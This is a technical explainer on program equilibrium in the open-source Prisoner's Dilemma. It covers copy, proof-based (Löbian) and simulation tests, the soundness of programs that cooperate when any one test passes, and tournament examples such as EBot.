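# Programs that cooperate if any of several source-code tests passes

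## Programs that read each other's code and the tests they use

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then chooses its player's action. Game theorists have studied these games since the 1980s, mostly for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they let two selfish players cooperate in a single round where ordinary game theory predicts that both defect. The programs that achieve this test their opponent. One checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, another searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a third simulates the opponent. Each test misses some opponents that another would accept. A combined program runs several tests and cooperates if any of them passes. Whether such a program is safe to submit, and whether the order of its tests matters, depends on how the individual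 tests work.

### The game

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are easy to remember from Oesterheld's description of the game in Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. Each player chooses between taking 1 for themselves and giving 3 to the other player. Taking the 1 leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

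In the program game, p(q) is the action that program p outputs when given the source code of q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the actions are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. Programs may use random numbers, in which case expected payoffs count. Every program must produce an action, so the rules can either admit only programs that halt or treat a program that runs forever as if it had defected.

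A pair of programs (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player can get a higher payoff by switching to another program while the other player's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) introduced the name. Two simple programs are CooperateBot, which ignores its input and cooperates, and DefectBot, which ignores its input and defects. Two CooperateBots earn 3 each, but they are not in equilibrium, since either player could switch to DefectBot and earn 4. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium and earn 1 each. The question is whether any program can earn both players 3 in equilibrium.

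A second property, which concerns a single program, is being unexploitable. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call a program X unexploitable if no program Y exists for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D, where C and D stand for cooperate and defect. An unexploitable program never gets the payoff of 0. DefectBot is unexploitable, so the property alone is not worth much. It becomes useful when the program also cooperates with its own copy. If such a program makes no random choices, a player who faces it can earn at most 3, because earning 4 requires defecting against a cooperator. Submitting the same program already earns 3, so two copies are in equilibrium. Vladimir Slepnev made this argument in *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong.

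### How a program refers to its own text

Most of the programs below refer to themselves. A simple way to allow this is for the rules to give every program its own source code as an extra input. A program can't contain a full quotation of its own text, since the quotation would have to contain another quotation, and so on without end. Oesterheld assumes the extra input for convenience and notes that the same results hold without it, because a program can reconstruct its own text. A program that prints its own text is called a quine.

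Suppose a player wants a program that computes f(s, q), where s is the program's own text, q is the opponent's text and f is any computable rule. The player can construct it in three steps.

1. Write a program g with two inputs, x and q. It treats x as the text of a two-input program, works out the text of "x with its first input fixed to x", calls the result s, and computes f(s, q).
2. Fix the first input of g to the text of g. The result is a program p with one input.
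3. When p runs on q, it works out the text of "g with its first input fixed to g". That text is p. So s is p's own text, and p computes f(p, q) as desired.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that this works for every computable f in any standard programming language. The diagonal lemma does the same for formulas of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues use this lemma because their "programs" are formulas.

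### The copy test

The oldest test compares texts. The program Cooperate with Copies, or CwC, reads:

```
CwC(opponent):
    if opponent's text = CwC's text:
        return C
    return D
```

Two copies of CwC cooperate because their texts are equal. If a player submits any other program against CwC, CwC defects and that player earns at most 1 instead of 3. The pair of copies is therefore an equilibrium, and it requires no logic beyond string comparison. Tennenholtz presented the idea as a consequence of John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

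Preston McAfee described the program in 1984, Howard in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), and Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book, all before Tennenholtz. Accounts differ on who came first. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further, while Oesterheld begins the list with McAfee. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

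The copy test is crude, but Tennenholtz used it to prove a folk theorem, which characterises every payoff that players can sustain in equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them at least 1. For instance, both players can submit a program under which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates 60 percent of the time, and which defects if the other program's text is different. Player 1 then earns 1.8 and player 2 earns 3.4, and neither gains by deviating. According to Oesterheld, none of the more flexible approaches is enough to prove this theorem for general games with many players.

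The guarantee depends on comparing the whole text. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which entrants checked the opponent's code for a particular word. He remembered that the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Requiring identical code prevents this, because an exact copy that receives the same input must run the same test and reach the same result.

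### The proof test

The second kind of test ignores spelling and looks at behaviour. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. One can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so PA can express and prove statements about what a program returns. The program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", reads:

```
DUPOC(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) = C":
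        return C
    return D
```

This is not yet a program, because no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. The bounded version, DUPOC(k), checks every string of at most k characters to see whether it is a valid proof. Each check is mechanical, so DUPOC(k) always halts. □X means "X has a proof in PA", and □_k X means "X has a proof of at most k characters". Both are statements of arithmetic, so PA can reason about them.

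DUPOC is unexploitable, provided PA proves only true statements. If DUPOC cooperates, it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate.

The outcome is much less obvious when DUPOC meets its own copy. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each one's cooperation depends on the other finding such a proof. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several talks, what the programs would do. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent guessed that the searches would run out without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

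They were wrong, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

> If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

In words, if PA proves "if X is provable, then X", then PA proves X. This condition is restrictive because PA does not prove □X → X for every X. For example, if X is "0 = 1", then □X → X means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent.

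Let X be the statement "DUPOC(DUPOC) = C". Cooperation now takes four lines:

1. By the code of DUPOC, PA proves □X → X: if a proof of X exists, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
3. So the search for a proof of X succeeds, and DUPOC returns C.
4. Both players run the same program on the same input, so both cooperate and earn 3.

The regress that misled the audiences never starts, because neither program has to simulate the other's search. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids it by using a sentence that refers to itself. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Ψ for which PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → X). Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → X has one too, and so does □Ψ, since PA can verify any given proof. Together these yield a proof of X. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA proves □Ψ → □X. If PA also proves □X → X, then it proves □Ψ → X, which is equivalent to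 Ψ. Since PA now proves Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and X follows.

For people who accept each step but still feel that a mechanism is missing, *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a LessWrong post, offers an equivalent definition that makes the reasoning easier to follow. A program betrays its opponent if it defects even though PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. The post's program cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent does not betray it. This program never betrays anyone, because if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, then PA also proves that the opponent does not betray the program, which therefore cooperates. PA can prove this from the code, so when two such programs meet, each finds the proof it needs. The proof that this definition agrees with DUPOC's still depends on Löb's theorem.

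These results also hold for programs that can actually be run. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proof lengths, and Critch and colleagues use it to show that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy for every sufficiently large k. Their program searches for a proof by going through strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and a program that tried the right proof first would finish almost at once.

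Critch and colleagues also define CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. For large k, two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other, by the same argument with C and D exchanged, even though CUPOD(k) looks like the more generous of the two programs. In both cases, the copies produce the outcome they try to prove, so a designer who wants cooperation has to make the program search for a proof of cooperation.

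The proof test goes back to Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it. A later post, also titled *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, dates the idea to 2010. Slepnev's puzzle *AI cooperation in practice* used a slightly different condition, in which program A looks for a proof that A and B return the same value. The LessWrong post *Is there only one FairBot* shows that this condition and DUPOC's are equivalent in PA. Barasz and colleagues published the program as FairBot, with Slepnev's proof that it cooperates with itself.

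### Two variations on the proof test

CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues introduced, stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(opponent) = C,
                  then opponent(CIMCIC) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates too. This is weaker than the statement DUPOC has to prove, "the opponent cooperates", which immediately implies it. CIMCIC still can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if it has proved the implication, and then its opponent must cooperate as well. Against an exact copy, the two halves of the implication are the same sentence, so it is a tautology with a very short proof, and both copies cooperate. Oesterheld pointed out in Filan's interview that this makes CIMCIC an easier introduction to proof-based cooperation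 than DUPOC.

Both programs also cooperate with CooperateBot, even though defecting would earn them 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case and get the higher payoff.

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

Here PA+1 is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. The second search needs this assumption because PA alone cannot prove that a proof-based program defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as DUPOC, and it cooperates with its own copy, again by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot requires both of its tests to pass, whereas a combined program needs only one to pass.

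### The simulation test

Perhaps the most natural idea is to run the opponent's program on one's own source code and copy whatever it does. Against most simple opponents this works. Against its own copy it never finishes, because each simulation starts another simulation. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired it by adding a small probability ε of cooperating without looking. The result is the ε-grounded Fair Bot, or εGFB:

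```
εGFB(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(εGFB)
```

When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. The chain stops at each level with probability ε, so it eventually stops with probability 1. The last copy in the chain cooperates, and each copy above it does the same. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. In εGFB, the simulations play the role of the earlier rounds.

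εGFB is not unexploitable in the strict sense. Against DefectBot it cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 when it does. For an equilibrium this need not matter, because the question there is only whether the opponent gains. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability x when it faces εGFB, both in the simulation and in the actual game. Then εGFB cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Working through the payoff table, the opponent earns

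1 + 3ε + x(2 − 3ε)

on average. As long as ε is below 2/3, this rises with x, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 3. At exactly 2/3 every x earns 3, and above it defection pays. This calculation recovers the limit of 2/3 that Oesterheld states for these payoffs.

The following table shows what each program plays against a copy of itself and against the two trivial opponents. The entries are correct if PA+1 proves only true statements and the proof searches are long enough.

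| Program | Against its own copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CwC | C | D | D |
| DUPOC | C | C | D |
| CIMCIC | C | C | D |
| PrudentBot | C | D | D |
| εGFB | C | C | C with probability ε, otherwise D |

### Why combine the tests

All five programs cooperate with their own copies, so one test is enough when both players submit the same program. A program may need more than one test to cooperate when the other player has written a different program.

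CwC fails when the two programs differ even trivially. One extra space in the opponent's file turns mutual cooperation into mutual defection, and so does writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but those who write their programs independently will hardly ever write the same one.

A proof search can handle such differences, but it finds only proofs that fit within its limit. DUPOC(10) defects even against CooperateBot, because k = 10 is too small for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates. Raising k solves that case, but harder ones remain. Critch and colleagues observe that DUPOC cooperates only with opponents that cooperate legibly, so it defects against an opponent made of "spaghetti code" even if that opponent would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising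 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical for this kind of reason. Their example is a large neural network, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

A program can simulate its opponent without understanding the opponent's code, but the simulation can take a long time. Two copies of εGFB go through (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations on average, which is 99 for ε = 0.01 and 999 for ε = 0.001. A smaller ε loses less to defectors but requires more computation. A time limit can prevent cooperation. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a blog post on the same problem, describes a program called BudgetBot that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can therefore defect against εGFB when it would have cooperated given more time.

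The tests have different weaknesses. A copy test takes almost no computation and would immediately settle the case where two copies of εGFB run 99 simulations. A simulation can show that an opponent cooperates when its code is too complicated for a proof. This suggests a program, P, that tries several tests and cooperates if any of them passes. Barasz and colleagues mention a very simple program of this kind, a CliqueBot with a list of acceptable source codes that cooperates if the opponent matches any entry. They find it brittle because someone has to draw up the list in advance. They add that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate with the modified CliqueBot.

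In a conversation with Oesterheld in February 2026, Filan sketched something closer to the full program. This version of εGFB first checks whether the opponent's text equals its own or that of the ordinary εGFB, and simulates only if both checks fail. Filan immediately conceded that this might not achieve much, since the other player could have added some spaces, and suggested putting in a proof search at that point.

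## When accepting any passing test is safe

The combined program P uses the tests of CwC, DUPOC and εGFB, with its own text wherever those programs refer to themselves.

```
P(opponent):
    if opponent's text = P's text:            # copy clause
        return C
    if a proof of length at most k
       shows "opponent(P) = C":               # proof clause
        return C
    with probability ε:                       # random clause
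        return C
    return opponent(P)                        # simulation clause
```

P checks its clauses from top to bottom and stops at the first one that returns an action. Each choice of k and ε gives a different text and therefore a different program. If the opponent makes random choices, the proof has to show that the opponent cooperates whatever its random bits are. Oesterheld treats such programs as deterministic programs that take an infinite string of random bits as an extra input.

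Filan found it intuitively compelling to prove cooperation where possible and simulate otherwise, but thought someone should check whether this works on the proof side.

### The soundness condition

It is easiest to start without randomness. Let M be a deterministic program that runs several tests on its opponent, cooperates if at least one passes, and defects otherwise. Assume that every test halts. A test is sound for M if every program q that passes it really cooperates with M, so that q(M) = C. Then:

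> M is unexploitable if and only if every one of its tests is sound for M.

This does not come from a published paper, but it follows from the definitions in two steps.

1. Suppose every test is sound and M cooperates with some q. Then q passed at least one test, and since that test is sound, q(M) = C. So M never cooperates with a defector.
2. Suppose one test is not sound. Then some q passes it and still has q(M) = D. One pass is enough for M to cooperate, so M(q) = C and q exploits M.

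Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove the single-test case for DUPOC and CIMCIC in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and the proof checker Lean has verified their proof.

Because M cooperates if any test passes, one unsound test can make it cooperate with a defector, even if its other tests are sound. For example, PrudentBot's second test checks that the opponent defects against DefectBot. DefectBot passes this test, so M would cooperate with DefectBot if it included the test. The test is harmless in PrudentBot, which also requires that the opponent provably cooperate with PrudentBot.

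As Slepnev argued, if M is unexploitable and cooperates with its own copy, the two copies are in equilibrium, because no opponent can earn more than 3 against M. Conversely, if some program q exploits M, a player can earn 4 by switching from M to q. So a deterministic program that cooperates with itself is in equilibrium with its copy exactly when it is unexploitable, which for M is when all of its tests are sound.

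P's proof clause is sound if PA proves only true statements. The limit k doesn't affect soundness, since a small k only makes the search miss proofs. Against deterministic opponents that always halt, the proof system need only be a consistent extension of PA. If q(P) = D, writing out the run of q step by step proves q(P) = D, so a system that also proved q(P) = C would be inconsistent.

Opponents that may run forever require more care. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot can search for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" and still cooperate with a FairBot that uses PA+1. But another opponent might search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and cooperate only if it finds one. Its search never ends, which counts as defection. The false axiom implies that the search succeeds, so the first FairBot "proves" that this opponent cooperates, and the opponent exploits it.

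The random clause is not a test, and it weakens the guarantee by ε. An opponent that is certain to defect against P fails the copy and proof clauses, and simulating it returns D. P therefore cooperates with probability exactly ε. On average, P earns 1 − ε and the opponent earns 1 + 3ε, or 0.99 and 1.03 when ε = 0.01.

The same limit applies to opponents that only sometimes defect. Suppose q cooperates with P with probability x. If q passes the copy or proof clause, x is 1 and both players earn 3. Otherwise P cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, as εGFB does. q finishes 4 ahead of P when only q defects, 4 behind when only P defects, and level otherwise. Its average lead is therefore four times P's probability of cooperating minus q's, or 4ε(1 − x), which is at most 4ε. In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld used this kind of lead to measure how exploitable a strategy is. Tit for tat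 is slightly exploitable in the same way, because it loses the first round to a player who always defects. Finding how large ε can be before defecting becomes profitable takes a separate calculation.

### Tests aimed at the wrong program

The definition of soundness includes the words "for M" because a test can be sound for one program and unsound for another. The easiest way to get this wrong is to join existing programs without changing them:

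```
J(opponent):
    if CwC(opponent) = C or DUPOC(opponent) = C:
        return C
    return D
```

CwC and DUPOC are both unexploitable, so J looks safe. But CwC compares the opponent's text with CwC's text, and DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC. Neither test is about J. The following opponent takes advantage of this:

```
OnlyDUPOC(opponent):
    if opponent's text = DUPOC's text:
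        return C
    return D
```

The match between J and OnlyDUPOC goes as follows.

1. J runs DUPOC on OnlyDUPOC, and DUPOC looks for a proof that OnlyDUPOC(DUPOC) = C.
2. That statement is true. The proof only has to compare DUPOC's text with itself, so a moderate k is enough. DUPOC returns C, and so does J.
3. OnlyDUPOC compares J's text with DUPOC's, finds that they differ, and returns D.

J earns 0 and OnlyDUPOC earns 4. The proof is correct, but it is about a match between OnlyDUPOC and DUPOC, while the actual match is between OnlyDUPOC and J. If OnlyDUPOC had played DUPOC, it would have cooperated and both would have earned 3.

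Plain CwC, which may look less contrived than OnlyDUPOC, also exploits J. CwC's text passes the first half of J's condition, so J cooperates, but CwC defects because J's text is different from CwC's.

Simple trials would not reveal the problem, because J cooperates with CooperateBot, defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with its own copy if k is large enough. The last result holds because DUPOC provably cooperates with itself, so J provably cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC therefore accepts J, and so J accepts its copy. Two copies of J earn 3 each, but they are not in equilibrium, since either player could earn 4 by switching to CwC.

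A misdirected test can also reject a program that would have cooperated. Duclaux and colleagues define DupocTrollBot, which defects against the exact text of DUPOC and cooperates with everyone else, including J. But J's second test checks how DupocTrollBot treats DUPOC, so the test fails and J defects. J earns 4 here only because its test gave the wrong answer.

A test that reconstructs its own text, as a quine does, will reconstruct the wrong text when a programmer copies it into a larger program. The programmer can avoid this by writing each test as a function of two texts, the program that uses the test and the opponent, and passing in the whole combined program as the first. When P plays OnlyDUPOC, its proof clause searches for a proof that OnlyDUPOC(P) = C. That statement is false, so no proof exists, and P cooperates with probability ε and otherwise returns D, the result of the simulation.

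### The exact-copy test inside P

The copy clause is sound whatever the other clauses do. If q's text equals P's text, then q(P) is P(P), and P(P) = C because P runs the copy clause first and cooperates when it passes.

The clause also makes P cooperate with its own copy, which is the other half of the equilibrium condition. Two copies of P cooperate after one comparison, for every k and every ε. Cooperation between two copies of DUPOC(k) depends on Löb's theorem and a sufficiently large k, and between two copies of εGFB it requires a chain of simulations.

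The clause does not make a plain CwC cooperate with P. CwC cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, and P has extra clauses, so CwC(P) = D whatever P does. Adding CwC's test to P therefore creates a new clique whose only member is P, separate from CwC's. Oesterheld observes that CwC is incompatible with DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGFB for the same reason.

Small differences between versions of P matter just as much. A version with k = 1,000 and one with k = 1,001 fail each other's copy clause, so they have to rely on the remaining clauses.

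A designer could loosen the comparison by first removing spaces and comments from both texts. This is sound if the removal never makes two programs with different behaviour look the same. Removing comments is usually harmless, but removing all spaces is risky in a language such as Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a condition or a loop. Searching the opponent's code for a particular word, as entrants did in the early tournament, isn't sound.

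### Lists of accepted programs

A program can also accept particular source texts other than its own. Adding q to P's list makes P cooperate with q, so the entry is sound if P's cooperation leads q to cooperate in return. CIMCIC searches for a proof of this implication, but a list's author has to check it before the game.

Filan's sketched program F, which lists the text of εGFB, passes this check. When εGFB faces F, it cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates F on εGFB. In the simulation, F finds εGFB on its list and returns C, which εGFB copies, so εGFB always cooperates with F. Listing εGFB also saves time, because a match between them needs at most one simulation instead of a long chain. Even a program that always simulates its opponent, without any random clause, would be safe to list.

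Listing CwC is never safe. F would cooperate, but CwC would defect because F's text differs from its own, so F would get 0 and CwC would get 4.

The table below shows several entries for a simple program L, which cooperates with its own copy and with one listed text and defects against all other programs.

| Text on L's list | What it does against L | Safe to list? |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates with everyone | Yes |
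| εGFB | Cooperates at random or copies L's cooperation | Yes |
| DUPOC(k) | Cooperates if it can prove within k that L accepts it | If k is large enough |
| PrudentBot | Also needs a proof that L defects against DefectBot | If its searches are long enough |
| CwC | Defects, since L's text differs | No |

The proof that DUPOC(k) needs is short, because it only has to follow L to the line with the list, but it still has to fit within the limit set by k. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, which here has to refer to both programs. They prove that DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot for all sufficiently large k, but they don't specify how large. Anyone who lists DUPOC(k) would therefore have to check that the particular k is large enough. If it is too small, DUPOC(k) would get 4 and L would get nothing.

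PrudentBot is a safe entry for L but not for F. L certainly defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can prove this and cooperate. F's random clause makes it cooperate with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore can't prove that F defects, so it defects against F, and including it in F's list would be a mistake. Oesterheld defines a more tolerant PrudentBot that only requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. F can list that version if θ is at most 1 − ε and the searches are long enough.

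Editing a list changes the program's text, which can make older entries unsafe. Suppose P lists a program q that cooperates only with P's exact text. If P's author adds a second entry, P's text no longer matches the one q requires, so q defects while P still cooperates with q. The author therefore has to recheck every entry that compares texts after each change.

Two programs that list each other raise a further difficulty. If A contained B's full text and B contained A's, each text would have to be longer than the other. Both programs have to compute the two texts instead, which takes a double version of the self-reference construction:

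1. Write two programs, U and V, that each take three inputs: x, y and the opponent's text.
2. Both work out two texts: a is "x with its first two inputs fixed to x and y", and b is "y with its first two inputs fixed to x and y". Both cooperate if the opponent's text is a or b, and defect otherwise.
3. Let A be U with its first two inputs fixed to U and V, and let B be V with the same two inputs fixed.

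When either A or B runs, x is U and y is V, so a is A's text and b is B's text. Logicians call the general result the double recursion theorem. A and B accept only each other and their own copies, all of which cooperate in return, so both are unexploitable and (A, B) is a program equilibrium. The players no longer need identical programs, but they still have to agree on both texts in advance.

These arguments assume that each player cares only about their own program's payoff. A tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold let people submit up to three programs and bet on which would win. Filan, who took part, realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two helpers that cooperate with the third program and defect against everyone else, and to bet on the third. A test in a helper's list can be unsound without harming the helper's author, who profits when the favoured program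 exploits the helper.

### EBot, a program with misdirected tests

A program from a 2013 tournament on LessWrong shows the same error in practice. EBot combines a veto with two tests, either of which is enough for cooperation:

```
EBot(opponent):
    if opponent(DefectBot) = C:        # veto
        return D
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = C:
        return C
    if opponent(MirrorBot) = C:
        return C
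    return D
```

MirrorBot runs its opponent on MirrorBot's own text and copies the result. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists entry E, under the name Devin Bayer, in tenth place out of 21 with 30 points. Because many entries played at random, a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, and E again came tenth, averaging 28.75 points. The top three programs in the original run ignored the opponent's code and chose at random.

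Both of EBot's positive tests concern how the opponent treats some other program, so neither establishes that the opponent cooperates with EBot. Duclaux and colleagues include EBot in a table of matches between eight programs, with outcomes checked in Lean. Two programs in the table certainly exploit it: TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and OBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. TitForTatBot's rule was public because the tournament's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, used it for the sample entry.

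EBot decides what to do against TitForTatBot in two steps:

1. It runs TitForTatBot on DefectBot. TitForTatBot sees that DefectBot defects against CooperateBot, so it defects. The veto does not apply.
2. It runs TitForTatBot on CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with its own copy, so TitForTatBot cooperates. EBot's first positive test passes, and EBot cooperates.

TitForTatBot then makes its own decision:

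1. It runs EBot on CooperateBot.
2. EBot finds that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The veto applies, and EBot defects.
3. TitForTatBot therefore defects against EBot.

With the payoffs above, EBot earns 0 and TitForTatBot earns 4. EBot's test correctly showed that TitForTatBot cooperates with CooperateBot. But EBot does not behave like CooperateBot, and TitForTatBot treats the two differently.

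Removing the veto would fix this match, because EBot would then cooperate with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot would cooperate with EBot. But OBot would still exploit EBot, because the underlying problem is the misdirected test. OBot passes that test by cooperating with CooperateBot, then defects against EBot because EBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, even without the veto.

EBot cooperates with its own copy. The copy fails the first positive test because the veto makes EBot defect against CooperateBot, but it passes the second, the MirrorBot test, because EBot cooperates with MirrorBot. Two copies earn 3 each, but a player could earn 4 by switching to TitForTatBot. Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of the game restricted to their eight programs, allowing players to choose among programs at random. EBot appears in only one of the 21 basic equilibria that generate all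 the others. In that equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time.

P does better against both exploiters because its tests check whether the opponent cooperates with P itself. P always cooperates with CooperateBot, whichever clause decides, so TitForTatBot cooperates with P. P detects this by proof or simulation and cooperates too, so both earn 3. OBot cooperates with P only if P's random clause makes it cooperate with DefectBot, which happens with probability ε. P cooperates with OBot if its random clause applies or if its simulation of OBot returns C, so the total probability is 2ε − ε². With ε = 0.01, P cooperates with OBot about 2 percent of the time, while EBot always cooperates with it.

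## Adding other tests to a proof search

Two versions of P with different proof limits fail each other's copy clause, and so do P and DUPOC. Both pairs can still cooperate if their proof clauses succeed. Slepnev's proof that two copies of DUPOC cooperate covers only programs whose sole test is a proof search. Adding other tests doesn't prevent this cooperation, because the argument requires only that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. The programs below make no random choices, since random opponents require a different kind of proof.

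### The Löb argument with extra tests

Suppose the two players submit different programs. Let A be the statement that player 1's program cooperates with player 2's, and B the statement that player 2's program cooperates with player 1's. The programs follow these rules:

- A holds if □B or S_A holds.
- B holds if □A or S_B holds.

S_A and S_B stand for any further tests, such as a comparison of texts or a list of accepted programs. Each test either returns "cooperate" or passes on to the next clause. Both programs then cooperate:

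1. From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B. PA can verify this, so it proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Lines 1 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Both proof searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle and use it to show that two differently written FairBots cooperate. Their FairBots have no further tests, but the argument also applies here because none of its five lines uses S_A or S_B. If the extra tests are also sound, both programs are unexploitable, and the pair is a program equilibrium even though their source code differs.

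Line 1 requires that every clause before the proof search halts without returning "defect", and that PA can prove this. Suppose player 1's program first searched PA for a proof of 0 = 1 and defected if it found one. If PA is consistent, this clause never causes a defection. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the program gets past the clause, and line 1 fails.

The argument doesn't require S_A and S_B to be sound. A program that combines a proof search with a check for a friendly word in the opponent's code still cooperates with DUPOC, but it also cooperates with any defector whose code contains that word. Cooperation with DUPOC is therefore no evidence that a program's other tests are safe.

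Some proofs of cooperation that avoid Löb's theorem can fail when extra tests are added. *Some constructions for proof based cooperation without Loeb*, a post on the Alignment Forum, pairs a program that cooperates if PA proves A → B with one that cooperates if PA proves A, where A means that the first program cooperates and B means that the second does. The post's argument relies on the first program cooperating only when it has found a proof. PA can then show that if A is true, A is also provable, which makes the second program cooperate. The post acknowledges that one has to know that the first program won't cooperate "for illegible reasons", and an extra test could be such a reason. The shorter argument would then fail, but the two programs would still cooperate, since a proof of "A and B" yields everything that either program looks for and Löb's theorem applies as before.

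### What changes when proofs have a length limit

Programs that stop searching at some point need the bounded version of Löb's theorem instead. It first appeared in a preprint, Critch (2016), and the journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. The theorem concerns a statement p[k] that depends on a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose PA proves, for all k above some number, that

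□_f(k) p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a threshold such that PA proves p[k] for all k above it.

To apply this to programs with extra tests, give both programs the same limit k and let p[k] be the statement that they cooperate with each other.

1. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. A few more lines, c characters in all, turn it into a proof that player 2's program cooperates, and similarly for player 1's.
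3. If k is at least 2c, both proofs fit within the limit. Both searches find what they need, and both programs cooperate.
4. So PA proves □_k/2 p[k] → p[k] for all k from 2c upwards, and the theorem gives p[k] for all sufficiently large k.

Critch and colleagues use these steps to show that DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k) cooperate with each other for large k. Extra tests don't affect the steps as long as PA can prove, for all k at once, that the tests don't stop the program from reaching its search.

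Critch's own cooperation theorem also covers programs with different limits. It uses a condition called G-fairness, where G is an increasing function. A program A_k is G-fair if PA proves the following for every opponent q:

> If there is a proof of at most k + G(length of q) characters that q cooperates with A_k, then A_k cooperates with q.

The condition for G-fairness is an "if", not an "if and only if", so a G-fair program may also cooperate for other reasons. Adding tests that can only make it cooperate therefore leaves it G-fair. By the theorem, if A_k and B_k are both G-fair and G grows fast enough, there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate whenever m and n are both greater than r.

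The limit has two parts: k leaves room for the reasoning about cooperation, and G(length of q) leaves room for the opponent's text, which appears in the statement the program has to prove. P and DUPOC(k), as defined so far, have only the fixed limit k. DUPOC(1,000) could never cooperate with a version of DUPOC that has a 2,000-digit limit written out in its code, because the statement to be proved would already be longer than 1,000 characters. A designer who expects opponents with long source code should therefore let the limit grow with the length of the opponent's text.

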